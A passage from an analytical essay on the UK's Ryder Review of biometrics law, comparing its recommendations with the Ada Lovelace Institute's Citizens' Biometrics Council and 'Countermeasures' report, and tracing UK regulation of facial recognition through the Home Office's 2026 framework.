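Ryder's argument depends on legal analysis and published examples. The ICO tells organisations that the stricter data protection rules for identifying people also apply if they use biometrics to learn something about a person or treat them differently. He considers this guidance helpful but open to challenge, because the legislation mentions only unique identification.

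He compares this with an earlier mistake about surveillance. Lawmakers assumed that because reading someone's messages is more intrusive than seeing whom they contacted and when, records of contacts needed far less protection. He thinks they could make the same mistake by treating classification as harmless compared with identification. The comparison is good, since an employer that rejects an applicant because software misjudged their face has harmed them whether or not the software identified them.

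His examples are more uneven. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border control project that tried to detect lies from people's faces, is clearly biometric classification. British police forces used the other example, software called Origins, to examine whether particular ethnic groups specialised in particular crimes. The CDEI had raised concerns about Origins, but Ryder doesn't say what biometric data, if any, the software used.

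The EU's data protection supervisor and its board of national regulators had called for a ban on using biometrics to classify people by characteristics such as ethnicity or sex. Ryder did not recommend a ban, citing a lack of evidence, but did recommend the same safeguards for classification as for identification. He was stricter about evidence here than on live facial recognition, where published calls for a halt had helped persuade him. The difference is defensible, because on live facial recognition he also had a court ruling, and a ban is a bigger step than a suspension. But recommending equal safeguards was still ambitious when so few witnesses had considered classification.

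Others have since reached similar conclusions. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* summarises a later report that proposed a new legal category, "biometrics-based data", to cover inference and classification. In 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK biometric surveillance exists in ‘legal grey area’*, the Institute suggested defining biometrics as data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which would apply whether or not the data could identify anyone. Ryder had kept the existing definition and asked for a new law to cover more uses of the data.

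### Private companies

The team set out to treat public and private uses of biometrics equally. Ryder says this failed because companies were less willing to engage, witnesses knew less about private uses, and there was less research to read. He adds that private uses aren't less important, and quotes the CDEI's view that the potential for "nefarious use" is as present in the private sector as in the public sector.

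Ryder fills some of the gap in the testimony with journalism and trade union research. The managers of the King's Cross estate in London had used facial recognition for two years, and police had given them details of people of interest. Eighteen Co-op shops used a system from Facewatch, which builds watchlists from the people its clients flag. Ryder worries that no specific rules govern who goes on such a list, which could lead to discrimination. He also singles out the workplace, where the accountancy firm PwC had developed a facial recognition tool to check whether people working from home had left their screens. The Trades Union Congress found that only a small proportion of workers had experienced biometrics at work.

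These cases show that there is a problem to study, but not how common such systems are, how well they work or what rules companies could realistically follow. Ryder accepts this and recommends further research, but the proposed statute, the LFR code and the suspension would all apply to companies in the meantime. The suspension is the most drastic of these, and he recommended it although no company appears on his list of witnesses.

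Some companies responded after the Review was published. In *Why biometric regulation needs to be risk-based and proportionate to use-cases*, published in August 2022, Matt Peake of Onfido, which checks identities online, called for rules based on the level of risk (Peake, 2022). He argued that checking the identity of someone opening a bank account is very different from police surveillance. He also noted that the Review was almost entirely about the public sector and offered to help with further work. A letter in City A.M.'s *Letters*, from another identity-verification business or possibly Onfido again, supported the Review "with a caveat" and used some of the same examples and very similar wording. In *Comment from Callsign on the Ryder Review* (Nooriala, 2022), the digital identity company Callsign welcomed the prospect of legislation and criticised facial recognition for failing to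 preserve privacy.

The disagreement over risk is smaller than it looks, because Kak had told the team much the same thing as Peake, and Ryder wanted separate codes for different sectors and technologies. The responses also did little to fill the gap in the evidence. They came from companies that sell identity checks, mostly the kind of one-to-one matching Kak considered least harmful, and not from shops that scan customers or employers that monitor staff, which would have had more to explain.

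The Institute published a new legal analysis in May 2025, again mainly about the police. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the Institute found the College of Policing's LFR guidance and the Metropolitan Police's own policy met some but not all of the requirements in *Bridges*. The Institute reasoned that, since police LFR is the most heavily governed use of biometrics, other uses are even less likely to be lawful. *Biometric Technologies*, by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the Institute's conclusion that governance outside policing is "even less adequate".

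This reasoning is weaker for companies than for public bodies. The *Bridges* requirements for clear legal rules come from human rights law, and a supermarket could fail to meet them without breaking the data protection law that does apply to it. The High Court's 2026 ruling also casts some doubt on the starting point, because the judges accepted the Metropolitan Police's safeguards.

The Institute's more useful contribution concerns how the two sectors affect each other. It warned that a law covering only police LFR could create "perverse incentives for outsourcing law enforcement responsibilities" to companies with fewer duties, according to Computer Weekly. It proposed obligations that rise with risk, much as Peake had wanted, and an independent regulator to enforce them. Hersey (2025), in *New UK regulator, framework needed for biometrics, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, reports that the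 Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, also said businesses were stalling because the law was uncertain. This fits Ryder's view that clear rules help responsible users, but he had asked for systematic evidence from companies, and this is one co-author's remark to a journalist.

Private use of LFR has meanwhile continued to grow. Another issue of *The Data Brief* reports that by 2025 Asda was trying out LFR in five shops in Greater Manchester and Big Brother Watch had complained to the ICO. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page points out that the Home Office nevertheless confined its December 2025 proposals to law enforcement, and argues that the police and private companies should follow the same standards when they use LFR in public places.

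## The Citizens' Biometrics Council, the joint publication and what followed

Nearly all of Ryder's witnesses worked on biometrics, policing or the law. The Institute consulted the public separately, through a survey and then a long series of workshops.

### From a survey to a council

YouGov carried out the online survey behind *Beyond face value* between 12 and 16 July 2019. People's answers depended heavily on who was using facial recognition and why. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), 70% thought the police should be able to use it in public places if it helped reduce crime, and 65% opposed a complete ban on police use. But 55% wanted the government to limit that use to specific circumstances, such as searching CCTV footage from a crime scene. People trusted companies much less: 77% were uncomfortable with shops using facial recognition to track customers,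 and 76% with employers using it in recruitment.

Nearly half of respondents (46%) wanted the right to consent or opt out. Among people from ethnic minorities the figure was 56%, according to King (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition and other biometric technologies*. Of this group, 34% supported everyday police use with appropriate safeguards, compared with 50% of white respondents. Only about 250 of the 4,109 respondents came from ethnic minorities, so the percentages for them could easily be off by about six points, but the 16-point gap over police use is much larger than that.

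The survey couldn't show what people would think if they knew more about facial recognition. In slides presented for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Carly Kind acknowledged that most people had heard of the technology but knew little about it, and that the questions didn't explain what safeguards existed. Respondents who accepted police use "with appropriate safeguards" therefore had to imagine what those were. The headline figures also reflect the majority's views, although minorities face a higher risk of a false match.

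The Institute therefore turned to deliberation, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before giving an opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) explains that the Institute wanted to understand people's reasons and let them write their own recommendations. A citizens' jury of 20 to 30 people seemed too small for the subject, and an assembly of 100 or more risked losing focus. A council was also the largest project the Institute could afford.

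### How the Council worked

The Institute planned for 60 members, 30 from around Bristol and 30 from around Manchester, to avoid a bias towards London. It hired Hopkins Van Mil, a public engagement firm, to run the workshops and recruit members through a market research agency. The agency looked for a mix of ages, ethnicities, incomes and attitudes to data, among other things, and members were paid to attend. Some dropped out during the pandemic, and the organisers found a few replacements. Fifty people took part in most of the workshops.

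The Institute also set up three smaller groups for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. Each had seven to twelve members and met twice, once to help plan the workshops and once to comment on the results. Some members also sat on the Council.

Each half of the Council was due to meet for three weekends between February and April 2020. When lockdown began in March, Bristol had finished two weekends and Manchester one. The organisers paused the workshops for six months, then held the remaining sessions on Zoom in September and October, in blocks of up to two hours. The Institute often says the members took part in 60 hours of workshops. This must be roughly the total for both groups, because the original plan was only 36 hours for each.

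Fourteen speakers addressed the Council, including regulators, police officials, academics, a campaigner from Big Brother Watch and people from three companies, among them Yoti. The Institute chose the speakers and materials, with advice from its oversight group. This gave it considerable influence over what members heard, and it had already called for a moratorium on facial recognition. However, the members could question everything, and the peer reviewers of the final report included Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police and an Ed Bridges of Cardiff University, presumably the man who took South Wales Police to court.

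The question before the Council was "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometric technologies?" The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the answers, which Aidan Peppin wrote, came out on 30 March 2021. It contains 31 recommendations in the members' own words, some of which repeat one another. The main ones were:

- a new law on biometrics, which one group called the Biometrics Act and wanted to back with prison sentences
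- a single independent body with the power to license uses and punish misuse
- no large-scale use of biometric technologies until the law was in place
- an ethics committee that would assess all uses, including commercial ones, and publish its findings
- opt-in consent when companies use biometrics
- accuracy of at least 99% for the police and 95% for everyone else.

Another recommendation was for 100% accuracy, which no biometric system can guarantee. Contradictions like this arose because the members worked in small groups and never had to agree on a final list. Peppin therefore warns readers not to treat the recommendations as a consensus. The Ada Lovelace Institute was less careful in its press release of June 2022, where it said that the Council "agreed on the need for a strong legal framework". Most members probably did agree, since law and oversight make up the largest group of recommendations,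 but the Council took no vote on it.

### What passed between the Council and the Review

Peppin's report on the Council came out 15 months before the Ryder Review, so Ryder had the Council's recommendations for more than a year while he finished his own. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) nevertheless describes the Council as having been "published alongside the Ryder Review". The Council held its last workshops in October 2020, the month of the first interview on Ryder's list.

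The Ada Lovelace Institute's project page states that the Council's recommendations "will be taken forward into the Ryder review". The page gives Ryder the title KC, which senior barristers have used only since September 2022, so someone updated the page after the Review had come out but left that sentence in the future tense.

There is little sign that Ryder kept this promise. In his evidence chapter, he writes that his team "benefited" from the Institute's work with citizens, which had produced "thoughtful recommendations", and he cites Peppin's report in a footnote. He doesn't say what any of the recommendations were. He doesn't mention the Council in the summary of his own ten recommendations, or cite it in his detailed arguments for the first eight. In his argument on classification, he cites a different Institute report, about assessing algorithms.

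The two sets of recommendations have a lot in common, including calls for a new law, clearer oversight and an ethics body that publishes its advice. But this overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Paul Wiles, Tony Porter, Ali Shah of the ICO and Chiswick all addressed the Council and gave evidence to Ryder. One Council member found it "remarkable really that everyone, without fail" had told them the problem needed sorting out. Ryder was struck by much the same agreement among his witnesses.

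More seems to have passed the other way, from Ryder's team to the Institute. Peppin's report cites two articles by members of the team, one on *Bridges* and one on the merger of the two commissioners' jobs. It also says that the Review "echoed" the Council's call for clearer legislation, although the Review would not be published for more than a year. The Institute either knew roughly what Ryder would conclude or assumed it did.

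Ryder could have drawn more on the Council about private companies' use of biometrics, where his own evidence was thinnest. The members had discussed gyms, banks, supermarkets and social media, and had questioned people from the industry. They couldn't have told him how common biometric systems were, but they could have explained which ones people minded and why. One member, for instance, thought that a gym gained very personal information from facial recognition while saving its customers hardly any time.

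### Public opinion and rights

Ryder asked his witnesses whether public consent, or the appearance of it, could replace legal protection. Baroness Williams and Kit Malthouse, the ministers he interviewed, thought the Conservative manifesto had dealt with the matter. They believed that winning the election gave the government the endorsement it needed to use biometric data and settled how far it could intrude on privacy.

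This argument is weak even on its own terms, because the manifesto had promised that the police would use biometrics within a strict legal framework. Voters who endorsed the technology had therefore endorsed the framework too, and ministers hadn't provided one. Porter told the team that there had been "no proper informed consent" to biometric technologies, because the public didn't fully understand how they worked or what they would lead to.

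Other witnesses doubted that public opinion should decide the question. Liberty thought the issues were complex and easy to misunderstand. The CDEI warned against following the majority when a minority might suffer more, a reasonable worry given the survey's results on police use. The ICO suggested citizens' councils so that any opinion that influenced policy would be informed.

Ryder's position ended up close to the ICO's. He writes in his foreword that a structured process such as a citizens' jury could give policymakers valuable information. But he thinks authorities too often treat a vague idea of public opinion, or "the mere fact of an election victory", as permission to intrude. He argues that legislators and regulators must decide how to protect fundamental rights, and that they "must not delegate" that job.

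Ryder is correct that a right is not worth much if a majority can give it away on someone else's behalf. But his position is hard to reconcile with what some Council members wanted. They recommended that neither government nor business take the lead in writing the new law, and that an independent panel including members of the public help to develop it. They also wanted people from across society on the ethics committee. Ryder's proposed board would consist of specialists in ethics, human rights and technology, perhaps with some retired police chiefs, and no places would be reserved for ordinary members of the public. His principle doesn't explain this omission, because Parliament could have given the public a seat on an advisory board without delegating anything.

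### *Countermeasures* and the two proposals for a halt

The Institute itself joined the two projects in *Countermeasures*, which it published with the Review on 29 June 2022. The Institute says it based its policy recommendations on both the Council's conclusions and Ryder's legal analysis. In January 2022 it had shown a draft of the recommendations to a group of Council members and asked whether it had represented them fairly.

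The summary in *Countermeasures* is mostly accurate, with a few slips. It dates one member's remark about voice recognition to January 2022, although Peppin had quoted the same words ten months earlier. It also says that Ryder proposed an ethics board to make sure the new law was enforced, but the board he proposed could only give advice.

The two sets of proposals differ most on enforcement. Under Ryder's scheme, a public body would have to seek the board's advice but could then reject it and publish its reasons. The Institute wanted a regulator to test whether a use was proportionate and to approve or refuse it in advance. This would apply to public bodies, anyone using biometrics in a publicly accessible space and anyone using them to make a significant decision about a person. A supermarket would need the regulator's approval to use LFR, as would an employer that wanted to use software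 to judge job applicants' expressions. This is nearer to the licensing body that Council members had asked for. It would also give the regulator far more work, but the Institute doesn't estimate how much.

Both documents call for a halt until a new law is in place, but the halts cover different things. The Institute's covers identification and categorisation in public services and in publicly accessible spaces, among which it counts supermarkets. The press release mentioned only "in public services", which makes it sound as if private companies could carry on.

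| Use | Ryder's halt | The Institute's halt |
|---|---|---|
| Police LFR in a shopping street | Covered | Covered |
| LFR in a supermarket | Covered | Covered |
| Picking people out of a crowd by their walk | Not covered | Covered |
| Software that guesses the mood of people in a shop | Not covered | Covered |
| LFR at the door of a private office | Unclear | Not covered |
| Software that guesses the mood of applicants in a company's video interviews | Not covered | Not covered |

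Ryder's executive summary calls for suspending live facial recognition "in public", but the heading of his detailed discussion calls for suspending it "in any circumstance", so it is unclear whether the suspension would cover its use in a private office.

The Institute's proposed halt is broader and rests on less evidence. In its recommendations chapter, *Countermeasures* gives reasons for every recommendation except this one. The best support from the Council is its request that there be no large-scale use before legislation. None of the 31 recommendations mentions categorisation, and Peppin's report explained biometrics only as technologies that identify people, though members worried about software that might guess someone's sexuality. Ryder had also heard little about categorisation, and had declined to recommend banning any form of it. The case for pausing it was therefore mainly the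 Institute's own.

### The official reception in 2022

The Ada Lovelace Institute presented both reports at the Royal Society. Its event page, *The Ryder Review and the future of biometrics governance*, lists four speakers, none of them a minister: Alex Paterson, a Council member; the Labour MP Chi Onwurah; Baroness Hamwee, the Liberal Democrat chair of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee; and Fraser Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

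Sampson said in the press release that the rules needed to be "comprehensive, consistent and coherent", and much clearer if the authorities were going to rely on the public's implied consent. Hamwee, whose committee had called for legislation three months earlier, said that principles such as transparency were "mere words" without a regulatory framework.

Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, also welcomed the Review. In *Commissioner welcomes independent biometrics review in England and Wales*, his office pointed out that Ryder had commented favourably on Scotland's legal framework and its statutory code of practice.

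These people were well informed but not neutral. Ryder had held up Plastow's powers as a model and had sided with Sampson against the government's plan to move Sampson's job into the ICO. The people who could introduce a bill were in the Home Office, and Malthouse had already said that legislation might stifle innovation.

### The ICO calls the Council back

The Institute had said in 2021 that it didn't plan to run the Council again, and that the bodies in charge of biometrics should do the consulting from then on. The ICO took this up in November 2022, when it worked with the Institute and Hopkins Van Mil to reconvene 30 people from the Council and ask them about its proposed guidance on biometrics.

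They thought the ICO had made significant progress on the concerns the Council had raised in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *UK citizens biometrics council says ICO guidance is a step*. They had doubts about how well it would enforce the guidance, and suggested that new laws might be necessary. In *Listening to the Public*, the ICO thanked them for a "valuable opportunity" to discuss its approach. These discussions gave the Council a more direct route into official policy than the Review had. But guidance only explains existing law, which both the Council and Ryder had found inadequate.

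### The law in late 2026

More than four years after the Review, the government accepted that the police needed a new legal framework. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office published *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to the consultation it had opened the previous December. In an announcement the same day, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised "tough new safeguards" and an independent watchdog to oversee how the police use current and future technologies.

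The government plans to introduce the new framework through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The framework would apply to law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, and businesses would get a separate code. As of mid-November these were still proposals, so the police were using live facial recognition under much the same patchwork of general laws and guidance that Ryder had described.

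On paper, this gives Ryder a good part of what he asked for on policing. The framework would extend beyond facial recognition to other biometrics and similar technologies, and a single watchdog might end some of the confusion over who is in charge. But he wanted one statute for public and private users, and a code for businesses will be much weaker than a statute unless it is legally binding. He also wanted everyone to stop using LFR until the law was ready, whereas the Home Office introduced its plans by praising the technology for helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

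Civil liberties groups still object to police LFR. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that they called it "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", and that the minister promised new laws after criticism of an "alarming escalation" in its use. The current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Professor Webster, responded on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he supported the framework but said lawmakers still had to define the safeguards.

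Webster, who isn't Scotland's commissioner, had also warned that the country was in a "perilous position" over police use of facial recognition, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*. Scotland has for several years had the independent commissioner and binding code that Ryder admired, but they evidently haven't been enough to reassure Webster.
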